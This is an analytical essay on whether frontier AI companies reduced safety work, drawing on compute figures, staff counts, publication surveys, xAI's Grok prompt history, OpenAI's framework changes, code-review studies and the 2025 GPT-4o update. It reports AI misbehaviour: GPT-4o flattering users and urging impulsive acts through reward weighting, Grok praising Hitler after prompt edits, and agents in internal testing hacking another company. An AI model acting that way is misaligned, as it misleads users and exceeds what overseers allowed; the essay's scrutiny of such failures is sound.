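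Coxon's account is good evidence of what his colleagues believed, and he had little to gain, since he left before any of his shares vested. But it is not evidence that Anthropic had already cut safety work. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he told Axios he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat competitors. He feared that this would come later, because people under pressure to race "have to cut corners". He had also worked there for only four months, on making models more capable, so he may not have seen every decision about safety.

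On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. A researcher who takes that advice faces a small version of Alder's problem. The company can hire someone who worries less and keep competing, with one fewer cautious person inside. Many people leaving at once would be harder to replace, which is a reason to make the appeal publicly.

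Supporters of staying argue that a few concerned people can do useful work even in a reckless company. They can set up monitoring of how staff use the models, test safeguards that need few resources, and collect evidence of danger that outsiders could not get. Some safety researchers have argued that ten such people might achieve a good deal if their measures caused little trouble for anyone else. Others reply that almost every useful measure makes someone's job harder, and that a company in a hurry could refuse them compute or stop them from publishing their findings.

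The choice to leave also depends on the job. A company that loses a safety researcher, rather than someone like Coxon who was making its models more powerful, loses one of the people who might have noticed that a model was dangerous. A safety researcher therefore needs a stronger reason to think the work would go better elsewhere.

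## Has safety's share of compute, staff and research fallen?

People who argue about why safety work lost out assume that it did, but the companies often deny this. Both sides can cite accurate numbers. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute and gives 10 to safety. Two years later it has 400 units and gives safety 20. The company can say that it has doubled safety's compute, and its critics can say that safety's share has halved, from 10% to 5%. The critics could add that only 10 of the 300 new units, about 3%, went to safety.

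The amount matters for what researchers can do. An experiment that needs 15 units was impossible at the start and is possible now, whatever the rest of the company is doing. The share is a better guide to the company's priorities, and it matters more for safety work that has to keep up with everything else. A company that runs four times as many AI agents, for example, needs about four times as much monitoring, so a doubled budget would leave half the agents unwatched. But finding a way to detect deception in a model might take the same amount of research however many chips the company owns. (OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20% was in effect an amount, because later growth did not raise it.)

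### One week of compute at Anthropic

Anthropic seems to be the only one of the five companies to have published a share. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that AI companies report three things, including how they allocate compute. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development in a sample week, 13 to 20 July, went to safety. For research driven by AI, the share was about 12%.

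Anthropic called these estimates conservative. When compute served safety and capability equally, the company counted it as capability work, according to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI*. That is the opposite of safetywashing, although Anthropic still decided which projects were mainly about safety. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company also warned that compute is an imperfect measure because some safety research depends more on human expertise.

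One week's figure cannot show a trend, and that week may not have been typical. If Anthropic was training a large model at the time, safety's share would have been lower than in a week between training runs.

Anthropic's IPO prospectus allows a rough guess at how much the company spends on compute for safety. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that the company spent at least $5.93 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, up from at least $1.20 billion a year earlier. If 6% of the 2026 figure went to safety, that would be about $360 million. To match that amount in the first half of 2025, safety would have needed nearly 30% of the spending, which is hard to believe. The two sources may define research compute differently, and the sample week fell just after the half-year ended, but the gap between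 6% and 30% is so large that the amount spent on safety very probably rose.

Safety's share could have risen or fallen. If it was 10% in early 2025, safety received about $120 million, and that amount has since tripled while the share has fallen by two-fifths, much as in the invented example. If it was 4%, both the amount and the share have risen.

### Spending on safety

Anthropic has not published a safety budget to go with its percentages. Reuters reviewed a draft of the company's prospectus in September 2026, and The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that the draft did not disclose how much Anthropic had spent on safety research. The draft did warn investors that the returns on this spending were unclear and that, as Anthropic's critics also say, safety research competed with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers.

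The public version, which followed in October, does not show how much goes to safety either. Tom's Hardware lists the three main costs as serving customers, research and development, and sales and marketing. Safety research presumably falls under research and development, but a reader cannot separate it from the cost of training the next model. Anthropic described its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and did not disclose how it decides the split.

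Anthropic's updated November prospectus ran to nearly 440 pages. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, an article from Barron's, picks out about a dozen of its most striking figures, none of which is a safety budget. They include Anthropic's estimate that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service. If Anthropic can estimate that, it could probably give a rough figure for safety research too.

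OpenAI gave figures for money it spends on outsiders when it answered a survey for the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which experts grade AI companies for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, has initially committed $25 billion to health and to what it calls AI resilience, which includes independent testing and safety research. In March 2026 it promised to invest at least $1 billion of this within a year. OpenAI has also budgeted $2 million for grants for research on AI and mental health, and received more than 1,000 applications for them.

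The foundation's money could pay for a lot of safety research, depending on how much goes to health. But OpenAI did not say how much it spends on its own safety teams, and a grant to a university does not help an OpenAI researcher whose request for chips was refused.

### Counting safety staff

The best-known staff count comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024. That August he told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety at the company remained. He didn't think those who left had coordinated their departures. "I think it's just people sort of individually giving up," he said.

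Kokotajlo's estimate is probably close. Goldman names eight people who had left, including the cofounder John Schulman, in addition to Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. With Kokotajlo, that makes 11 of the roughly 14 departures, assuming he counted all of them among the 30. But he counted how many of an original group remained, so the 16 would not include anyone OpenAI had hired since. His figures are therefore better evidence that experienced people were leaving than that the work had shrunk by half. He also acknowledged that some of those who stayed had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects.

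OpenAI replied that it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems". Some prominent researchers, including Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, would not have minded the departures, because they considered the worry about AI's threat to humanity overhyped and thought AGI was still decades away. Progress since 2024 has made that timetable much harder to defend.

Figures for 2026 are scarce. Zico Kolter testified in May that about 200 people at OpenAI worked on safety. He included many kinds of safety work, but Kokotajlo counted only people concerned with AGI, so the two figures do not show that safety staff grew more than tenfold.

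The Future of Life Institute's survey asked companies for a much more useful figure, the approximate number of full-time technical staff on each safety research team, counting each person once. It also asked them to distinguish immediate product safety from longer-term research. Only the Chinese company Z.ai gave a number, "10+", for a team working on product safety. OpenAI listed eight teams and projects without sizes. Anthropic and Meta named some of their teams, and no answer from Google DeepMind appears.

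xAI did not return the survey. The institute concluded that there was "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at the company, which fits what former xAI staff said in February. But a company that does not answer surveys will have little evidence on file either way.

Even when a company announces a change in safety staffing, it usually doesn't say how many people already worked on safety. In November 2026, for example, Anthropic said it had moved "dozens" of engineers to safety and security and would move 100 or more others. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* gives the company's total headcount as about 5,300 at the end of September. If "dozens" meant about 50, the two groups together made up roughly 3% of the staff. That is a substantial move, but it would double a safety staff of 150 and enlarge one of 1,000 by only about 15%.

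### What the companies publish

Researchers have also counted papers, which are public. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers work by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024. It includes papers that could help to develop AI systems unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse, provided they were on a company's website or their first author worked there. It sorts the 80 papers found into categories by best fit.

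| Category | What the research tries to do | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | Train models on human judgments, even where people struggle to judge | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Work out from a model's internals what it is doing | 19 |
| Robustness | Keep models reliable on unusual inputs | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | Test for dangerous abilities | 9 |
| Power-seeking tendencies | Detect and inhibit attempts to gain power | 3 |
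| Honest AI | Make models report their beliefs accurately | 3 |
| Safety by design | Build systems that are safe from the start, for example with proofs | 2 |
| Unlearning | Remove dangerous abilities | 2 |
| Model organisms of misalignment | Create small examples of deception to study | 1 |
| Multi-agent safety | Reduce risks from AI systems interacting | 0 |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | Limit the harm a misaligned model can do | 0 |

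The largest category gives some support to the view that companies prefer safety work with commercial value. Delaney and colleagues note that training on human feedback began as a safety technique and also made chatbots more helpful. But the category also includes the Superalignment team's experiments with weaker models supervising stronger ones, which had no obvious use in a product. Interpretability, the second-largest category, is also hard to sell, although rules requiring companies to explain automated decisions could make it more valuable.

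The researchers expected model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design to progress slowly without outside money, because companies had published little on them and had no growing incentive to do more. The study's count of zero for controlling untrusted AIs no longer describes the companies' work, since OpenAI's 2026 survey answers listed "safety oversight & control" among its projects. The study was not designed to show whether safety research was growing or shrinking, because it did not count the companies' other papers.

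Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. With the help of an OpenAI model, they classified 1,178 as about safety and reliability. Their definition was broader and included problems that appear after release, such as a chatbot misleading its users.

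Companies produced 383 of the safety papers and universities 795. The paper's table also lists 2,157 generative AI papers from companies and 6,104 from universities. These figures seem to exclude the safety papers, which have to be added to reach the total of 9,439. On that reading, safety made up 15% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. (Taking the table's labels literally gives 18% and 13%.) Either way, safety's share was somewhat larger at the companies. These are five-year totals, though, so they don't show whether safety's share fell towards the end of the period.

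Strauss and colleagues did find that corporate safety research increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, while work on bias waned. Only 4% of corporate papers dealt with high-stakes areas such as medicine, finance, persuasion and misinformation, compared with 6% of academic ones. They identified these papers by searching titles and abstracts for keywords, so they may have missed some. Their explanation is that companies have the best data on how their products harm people and the most to lose from publishing it.

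This complicates the charge that products displaced alignment research. Alignment and testing became more prominent in the companies' publications while OpenAI closed two of its safety teams. People who worry mainly about superintelligence might welcome the trend, but those concerned about chatbots giving dangerous medical advice would see it as neglecting current users.

Publications can also give a false impression of a company's priorities. Suppose a company publishes 20 safety papers and 80 others in one year. The next year it keeps its best methods secret and publishes 20 of each. Safety has gone from 20% of its papers to 50% without any extra safety work. Google DeepMind's reported six-month embargo on strategically important papers could have this effect. Pressure on safety researchers not to publish would lower safety's share, and Kokotajlo described such a "chilling effect" at OpenAI.

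Much safety work never becomes a paper. In August 2026 Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time on its main internal platform, and it screened their actions before they took effect. Its monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than a billion decisions it screened that month, or over 20,000 in total. A count of papers would not include the work of building and maintaining this system unless someone at Anthropic wrote it up.

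### Grading companies from outside

The Future of Life Institute tries to judge safety practices as a whole. For its July 2026 index, it gathered evidence on nine companies from published documents, news reports, test results and its survey, up to 3 June. It organised the evidence under 37 indicators in six areas, ranging from tests for dangerous abilities to protection for whistleblowers. Seven experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, graded the areas they knew. They could weigh the indicators as they liked, and the institute averaged their grades.

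Anthropic scored highest, earning a C+ with 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4. OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, both a C, while xAI failed with 0.65. The institute did not grade Microsoft. OpenAI had received a C+ in the previous edition, but its apparent decline means little, since a score of 2.3 would have kept the grade and one passage of the report still gives it a C+.

xAI's fall from fourth place to seventh is larger. It failed to return the survey for the first time, and answering the survey is itself one of the 37 indicators, so some of the fall may reflect its silence. Another indicator is whether a company has endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. A company could be careful and still disagree with that.

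Mistral, the French company that came last, objected that the framework did not suit its approach, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral releases models that anyone can download and modify. The objection is fair for some indicators, because a developer has little control over a model that runs on other people's computers. It is less convincing for tests done before release. OpenAI told the institute that it had trained its own open model, gpt-oss, on dangerous biological and hacking tasks to estimate the worst that others could do with it.

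The reviewers' most serious finding about the leading companies was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had put anything lasting in its place. But a company can weaken a pledge without taking anyone off safety work, as Anthropic apparently did.

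None of the 37 indicators measures how much compute, staff time or money a company gives to safety. The institute also says it cannot verify companies' claims and must assume their official reports are true. A company could therefore keep publishing the same documents, and probably keep its grade, while halving the hours its staff spend on the work behind them.

Outsiders cannot currently measure whether safety's share of these companies' compute, staff time or spending has risen or fallen since 2023, or how much safety research the companies leave unpublished. Insiders have given estimates for particular teams, mainly Superalignment, but not for a whole company over time. Anthropic may be the first to change this, because it plans to publish its measurements regularly and give independent evaluators enough access to monitor them. A second figure for safety compute, calculated the same way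 as the first, would start to show a trend.

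## What commit histories and pull requests show

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI keep the main code behind their leading models private, so outsiders cannot count how many commits go to safeguards and how many to products. They can read what the companies choose to publish, such as xAI's system prompts. They can also compare a company's successive tax returns and safety frameworks to build a history of changes.

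In *How do Machine Learning Models Change?*, Castaño, Cabañas and colleagues (2024) sorted more than 200,000 commits to over 50,000 models on Hugging Face. Their categories, such as model structure, parameter tuning and training infrastructure, describe what changed but not the purpose of the change. An engineer might tune a parameter to make a model refuse dangerous requests or to make it answer faster, and both changes would go in the same category. Comparing safety work with product work requires different labels.

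### xAI's Grok prompts

On 14 May 2025 xAI's chatbot, Grok, began telling users of the social network X about "white genocide" in South Africa, whatever they had asked. Someone who asked about a picture of a dog got a long reply about the killing of white farmers. xAI said that somebody had changed the system prompt without authorisation. It had given a similar explanation in February, when Grok was found to have instructions shielding Elon Musk and Donald Trump from criticism. According to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), the company promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, monitor Grok around the clock, and tighten its reviews so that no employee could make such an edit alone.

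xAI describes the repository as holding prompts for both its chat assistant and the @grok bot on X. Less than two months after the promise, xAI made a series of edits that many people followed closely.

| July 2025 | What xAI changed |
|---|---|
| By 6 July | Told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated, and to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased |
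| 8 July | Removed the "politically incorrect" line in the evening, after Grok had praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" |
| 11 July | Told Grok to be more independent and not to trust the mainstream media blindly |
| 15 July | Brought back an earlier prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers |

Most of the dates come from The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. Techyes reported the removal on the evening of Tuesday, 8 July.

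In the middle of the month xAI also fixed two unrelated faults. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI models, traced the fixes to particular commits. When users asked Grok 4 for its opinion, it sometimes searched for what Musk had said, so xAI added a line saying that answers "must stem from your independent analysis". When users asked for its surname, Grok searched the web and found the MechaHitler jokes, so xAI told it not to trust outside sources about its own identity. xAI later added the words "even when asked" to that instruction.

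xAI told Grok to think independently of Musk at about the same time as it restored a kind of answer that Musk had wanted. The edits may have affected different products, since the repository covers two. But a reader who saw only one edit would get a misleading idea of what the company was doing.

The best evidence of why xAI wanted politically incorrect answers is a public complaint by Musk, because the diffs don't include a reason. In June, after Grok told a user that violence by right-wing Americans tended to be deadlier, Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix.

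The New York Times ran Grok with each of the old prompts in turn and asked it the same 41 political questions, which came from a research centre at the University of Chicago. By 11 July, the edits had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, particularly those about government and the economy. Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination. The experiment measured the effects of the edits, which is far better than guessing them from the wording, but it covered only the prompts that the reporters had.

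On 12 July xAI blamed the failure of 8 July on three instructions, one of which told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison pointed out that this text did not appear in the published history. xAI said that an update to code upstream of the bot had been active for 16 hours and had made Grok susceptible to extremist posts by users. According to The Decoder, an outdated instruction had slipped into the prompt.

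Two days earlier, Willison had guessed that the published "politically incorrect" line and the one about media bias caused the problem. If xAI's account is right, he picked the wrong lines, even though he was an experienced reader and had the whole public history. xAI's staff may have made the same guess, because they removed the "politically incorrect" line on the night of the failure. They restored it a week later, either because they had decided it was harmless or because they still wanted the answers it encouraged.

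xAI's explanation is also a rare admission about product goals. In the text that Willison reproduces, the company said that the instructions had made the bot ignore its core values in some circumstances to keep its replies engaging. Engagement is a product goal, and here it overrode a safeguard, by the company's own account. But outsiders learned this from a statement that xAI chose to make, because the repository did not contain the instructions.

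Even a complete set of prompts would not show everything that shapes a chatbot's responses. Alex Mahadevan, an AI specialist at the Poynter Institute, told PBS that a single sentence can fundamentally change them. The programmer Ian Bicking, quoted by Willison, objected that a prompt could not push other companies' models into Nazism, so xAI must have been laxer about safety in general. They could both be right, since a sentence does more damage to a model with weak safety training. If so, a record of that training would be more useful than the prompts, but xAI has not published one. In April, The Decoder had already found a sign of other controls, as Grok had stopped naming Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation even though xAI said that the prompt was the same.

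Willison recommended that xAI update the repository automatically whenever it starts using a new prompt. As long as employees copy the prompts over by hand, Grok may have received lines that do not appear on GitHub.

### OpenAI's mission statement

OpenAI's nonprofit has to describe its mission in its US tax return every year. The tax authority can use the description to judge whether the organisation still deserves its tax exemption, so the wording has some legal weight. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, copied the statements for 2016 to 2024 into a repository in git, the software that keeps these edit histories, so that readers could see each change as a diff.

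In its first mission statement, OpenAI said it wanted to "help the world build safe AI technology" and was "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In 2018 it dropped a sentence about working as part of a larger community and sharing its plans openly. In 2021 it said it would develop and "responsibly deploy" safe AI itself, instead of helping the world to do so. In 2022 it added "safely", so that its mission was to build AI that "safely benefits humanity". The 2023 statement was the same. In 2024 OpenAI cut the statement to one sentence, that its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

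Accounts of this history, including the New Yorker investigation of April 2026, tend to focus on the removal of "safely". The word had been in the statement for only two years, but the statement had mentioned safe AI in some form since 2016, and the 2024 version dropped every mention of it. That version also dropped the assurance about financial return, and this change may better explain what was happening at a company that was courting investors.

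The edit doesn't show that OpenAI did less safety work. The Preparedness Framework of April 2025 opens with nearly the same sentence about benefiting all of humanity, and the next sentence commits OpenAI to "safely developing and deploying" its systems. The company was still making the promise, but in a policy its leaders can rewrite rather than in its description of itself to the tax authority. This does weaken the commitment, but the change is minor compared with a refused request for chips.

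The repository also shows that a git date doesn't prove when a commit was made. Willison says he had an AI coding tool help him "fake the commit dates" so that each statement appears under its own year. He made the whole history in February 2026. Git normally takes the date from the user's computer but lets the user enter a different one.

Git offers some protection against later tampering. It calculates each commit's identifying code from the contents, the date and the code of the commit before. If a company alters an old commit, that code changes, and so do all the codes after it. Anyone who kept an earlier copy can see that the two histories no longer match, but someone looking for the first time has nothing to compare it with. This hardly matters for the mission statements, because readers can check Willison's text against the tax returns.

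Copies that outsiders make at the time are better evidence of dates. The Open Terms Archive, a public-interest project, has software that regularly checks the published terms of online services, including those of AI companies, and commits any changed version to a public repository. The company does not choose the date or the commit message. The date is approximate, because the company could have made the change at any time since the previous check, but it is usually close enough to show, for example, when a company stopped forbidding some dangerous use of its model. Terms of service mainly set out what customers may do, so they contain very little about how a company treats its safety staff.

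### What OpenAI left out of its changelog

OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework as a finished document, without a commit history. To see what changed, a reader can check the changelog at the back or compare the two versions line by line. In April 2025 Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, found that the changelog did not list every change. "OpenAI is quietly reducing its safety commitments," he wrote, according to Fortune (2025).

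Adler's complaint was about fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a narrower set of examples. Someone who wanted help with a weapon might fine-tune a model on relevant material to make it more useful and less likely to refuse. OpenAI promised in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) to run its danger tests on ordinary models and also "on fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector", meaning for each kind of misuse.

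The 2025 version has no such general promise. OpenAI now says it will use the best available tools to test a version of the model that hardly ever refuses requests, and will adjust the tests to the access it expects an attacker to have. It gives fine-tuning as an example of what it would do before releasing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model and let anyone run and modify it.

OpenAI did not state in any of the changelog's 12 entries that it had narrowed its promise on fine-tuning. This omission is less blatant than it sounds. The sixth entry covers the relevant passage, although OpenAI describes the change there as "more detail" on how it draws out a model's abilities. OpenAI also introduces the list with "Key changes include", so it does not claim that the list is complete.

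A comparison of the two documents turns up other changes that the list leaves out.

| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 | In the changelog? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned versions | Test them for each kind of misuse | Given as an example for models whose weights OpenAI will release | No |
| Preparedness team | A dedicated team does the work | No mention of such a team | No |
| Reports to the board | Monthly, unless leaders change the interval | A board committee can ask for reports | No |
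| Outside checks on test results | Independent auditors will carry them out | Outside testing if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it, when feasible | No |
| Suspected violations | No procedure for staff reports | OpenAI will track and investigate them | No |
| Safety drills | At least once a year | Given lower priority | Yes |
| Persuasion by AI | A tracked danger | Handled under other policies | Yes |

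In August 2026, people argued about whether OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team. By then, the company's framework had not required one for more than a year, so OpenAI could have closed the team without breaking any rule in the document.

Most of the unlisted changes loosened the framework, which gives some support to Adler's word "quietly". But OpenAI also left out an improvement, the promise to investigate suspected violations, and listed two changes that critics were bound to dislike. This looks more like an incomplete summary than an attempt to hide bad news. Adler was "overall happy" to see the update, and ailabwatch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called it clearly better than the old version, though "totally inadequate".

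A decent argument for the new rule on fine-tuning is that a customer who can only chat with a model cannot retrain it, so testing a retrained version would exaggerate what that customer could do. Under the 2025 framework, starting to offer fine-tuning for an existing model can also trigger a new assessment. The argument is weakest on theft, because a spy who stole the weights could fine-tune the model even if OpenAI had not planned to allow it. A test designed around the expected access might not show how dangerous that would be.

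OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework again, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Readers can make the same comparison when the new version appears. The most important changes won't necessarily be the hardest to find. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the company's promise to pause, a much bigger retreat than anything in this table, and Anthropic announced it openly.

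### Who reviews the code

Pull requests also record whether anyone else reviewed a change before it was merged. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, used these records to find out whether people still review code now that AI writes so much of it. They collected pull requests from 2,135 public repositories of 224 organisations, including every public repository from 179 AI developers but only the AI projects from larger organisations.

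They compared the first three months of 2024, when their methods detected no AI-written pull requests, with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026. They gave each pull request eight weeks to be merged and collect reviews, so that older ones would not have an advantage. A pull request counted as reviewed if someone other than its author had submitted a formal review.

To identify AI's work, the researchers looked for traces such as a coding tool's signature in a commit, an account belonging to an AI agent, or the kind of branch name that a tool assigns. They put 42 "fleet" accounts, which had each merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter, in a separate group. That volume is usually a sign of automation, but the researchers did not check whether AI was involved. These are the results for June 2026.

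| Type of pull request | Number merged | Share reviewed by a person | Share reviewed, weighted by contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trace of AI | 33,535 | 78.8% | 78.2% |
| Trace of AI | 9,697 | 71.2% | 78.1% |
| Fleet accounts | 7,781 | 19.8% | 43.9% |

The gap between the top two rows depends on how projects are weighted. The ordinary share counts every pull request equally, so a few projects that merge many AI-written changes with little review can lower the figure. The last column weights each project by its number of regular contributors, and the gap disappears. On most projects, people probably review AI-written changes about as often as other changes.

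The rate for fleet accounts fell from around 50% in early 2024 to 19.8%, but much of the fall came from projects that were new or had not been active throughout the study. Among the 332 repositories that were active in every quarter, the fleet rate in June 2026 was 43.6%.

The study's monthly counts imply that the share of all merged pull requests reviewed by people fell from about 76% in early 2024 to 68% in June 2026. The rate barely changed for pull requests with no trace of AI. The overall rate fell because AI-written changes and fleet accounts, which get less review, made up more of the work.

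Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per line of code. In pull requests with no trace of AI, comments per thousand lines fell 54%, from 3.96 in early 2024 to 1.82 in June 2026. Bodkin and colleagues take this as a sign of reduced attention. But pull requests also grew, from roughly 370 lines to 600, and comments per reviewed pull request fell by only about 24%. A reviewer may not need twice as many comments for twice as many lines, especially as the line count includes automatically generated files, so attention probably declined, but by less than half.

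The comparison between AI and human work is less reliable than these two trends. Bodkin and colleagues found traces of AI in only 17% of the pull requests submitted in the last quarter, while Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have said that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Public projects may use AI less, but some tools leave no trace by default, and the first group in the table must include a good deal of AI-written code. That would make any difference in review look smaller.

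None of this measures safety work. A team can carefully review a change to a pricing page, and a safety researcher can merge a new test for dangerous abilities without any review. Review can also miss a danger in the code. The paper illustrates this with a fictional team whose software trains many variants of a model, scores them partly on safety, and passes the best one to other teams. AI wrote about 70% of the code, and people reviewed every pull request. The team's leader says that the software excludes training runs that stop early. In fact, it fills in their missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so it could select an unfinished model. Nobody on the team knows whether that has happened.

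### How to measure safety's share of commits

Even if a company opened its whole commit history, a researcher who wanted to know whether safety's share of the work had fallen would still have to decide what counts as safety work, choose what to measure it against, and correct for mistakes in the labels.

A workable rule might count a commit as safety work if its main purpose is to test a model for harm, to add or repair a safeguard, or to carry out alignment research. The researcher should read the diff as well as the message. In the earlier Fennel example, Dana's commit had the message "Shorten health answers" and removed the advice to ask a pharmacist. A product change like this, which weakens a safeguard, needs its own label because it would otherwise be grouped with the thousands of commits unrelated to safety.

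Counting repairs as safety work could also make a company appear to do more of it in a bad month than in a quiet one. xAI's removal of the "politically incorrect" line on 8 July would count, as would several of its other fixes that month. To test whether the labelling rule is clear enough, two people should label the same sample separately, without seeing the dates. If they often disagree, the rule is too vague.

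As with compute, safety's share of commits can fall while the amount of safety work stays the same. If product engineers get AI coding agents and go from 900 commits a year to 1,800, a safety team that still makes 100 drops from 10% of the total to 5.3%. Counting lines of code would distort the share even more if the agents write long files. The number of people who made at least one safety commit would be a better guide to staffing, but it would not show that a researcher's hours on safety had halved. Publishing several of these figures, along with the raw counts, is safest.

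Nobody can label hundreds of thousands of commits by hand, so a program has to label most of them, and such programs make mistakes. Castaño and colleagues mention one built to spot influential software changes. It found 74% of them, and about 87% of the changes it flagged were influential.

Labeling mistakes can distort a trend. In an invented example, the true share of safety commits falls from 10% to 6%. The program catches 70% of the safety commits and wrongly labels 3% of the others as safety, so it reports a smaller fall, from 9.7% to about 7.0%.

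| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| All commits | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| True safety commits | 100 | 60 |
| Safety commits that the program catches | 70 | 42 |
| Other commits that it labels as safety | 27 | 28 |
| Reported share | 9.7% | 7.0% |

The true share has fallen by 40%, but the reported share has fallen by only 28%. Nearly all commits are something other than safety work, so about the same number are falsely labelled as safety work in both years, and including them makes the reported fall smaller.

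The researcher can undo the distortion. Call the true share *p*, the reported share *r*, the catch rate *s* and the rate of false labels *f*. The reported share is then

*r* = *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*),

and solving for the true share gives

*p* = (*r* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*).

This is (9.7 − 3)/(70 − 3), or 10%, for the first year and (7.0 − 3)/(70 − 3), or 6%, for the second.

The researcher has to estimate *s* and *f* by checking a random sample by hand. An error in the catch rate cancels out of the percentage fall if the rate was the same in both years, but an error in the rate of false labels does not. If the researcher believed that the rate of false labels was 2% when it was really 3%, they would calculate a corrected fall of 35%.

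The catch rate might also change. If engineers start to write "guardrail" where they used to write "safety", the program might catch only half of the safety commits. The reported share would then drop from 9.7% to 7.7%, which looks like a cut of a fifth, even if the true share stayed at 10%. The researcher should therefore check a fresh sample from each year.

Other problems would remain even if every label were right.

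- Private work. If a company published its safety tools and kept its product code closed, safety's share would look too large, as it can with published papers.
- Rewritten history. A company can delete or replace old commits before it publishes a repository, and nobody outside would have an earlier copy to compare.
- Merged commits. Many teams "squash" a pull request, which combines all its commits into one and can also erase the traces of AI tools. Suppose that the 100 safety commits came from ten pull requests, and only the safety team starts squashing. Its count drops to 10 out of 910, or 1.1%, for exactly the same work.
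- Unknown motives. A diff can show that a safeguard has gone, but seldom why. OpenAI may have narrowed its promise on fine-tuning to save time before launches, or because the tests had taught it very little. The two versions of the framework would look the same in either case.

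## Did rushed tests and bypassed rules lead to worse releases?

A product can turn out harmless after rushed tests or cause harm after thorough ones. To show that neglected safety work made a release worse, critics need evidence that the company knew of a rule or warning, that it overrode it for a launch, and that harm followed. The harm also has to match the warning. If testers say that an assistant gives poor medical advice and it then leaks users' addresses, ignoring the testers did not cause the leak.

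These cases run from the strongest evidence of cause to the weakest.

| Case | Rule or warning | Did the company know? | Overridden for a launch? | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Testers' doubts | Yes | Yes | Harmful replies for several days |
| Bing chatbot in India, 2022 | Safety board review; a user's complaint | Some staff did | Microsoft tested without approval, then launched widely | Disturbing replies after the wider launch |
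| Grok Code Fast 1, August 2025 | 50% limit on lying | Yes | Yes, unless the limit exempted coding models | None known |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Rule on safeguards | Yes | Disputed | None known |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026 | Rule on new tests | Yes | Disputed | None known |
| GPT-4o launch, May 2024 | Promise to test; staff complaints | Yes | OpenAI shortened the tests but did not skip them | None known from the short tests |
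| Hugging Face break-in, July 2026 | Staff worries about monitoring | Yes | No, it happened in internal testing | Agents hacked another company |

### The update that flattered users

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began to roll out a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. It agreed with users far too readily, a behaviour researchers call sycophancy. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI started withdrawing the update four days later. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually candid account of how the company came to release the update.

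OpenAI trains a chat model partly by having it answer prompts, scoring the answers, and adjusting the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores come from several "reward signals", which measure things such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The company decides how much weight each signal gets. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed ChatGPT's memory and how recent its data was.

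Changes that look good separately can do harm together. As an invented example, suppose there are only two signals, one for general quality and one for users' ratings, and someone asks about a bad business plan. A frank answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.4 for users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9.

| Weight on users' ratings | Frank answer | Flattering answer | Training favours |
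|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.58 | Frank |
| 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.62 | Frank |
| 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.66 | Flattering |

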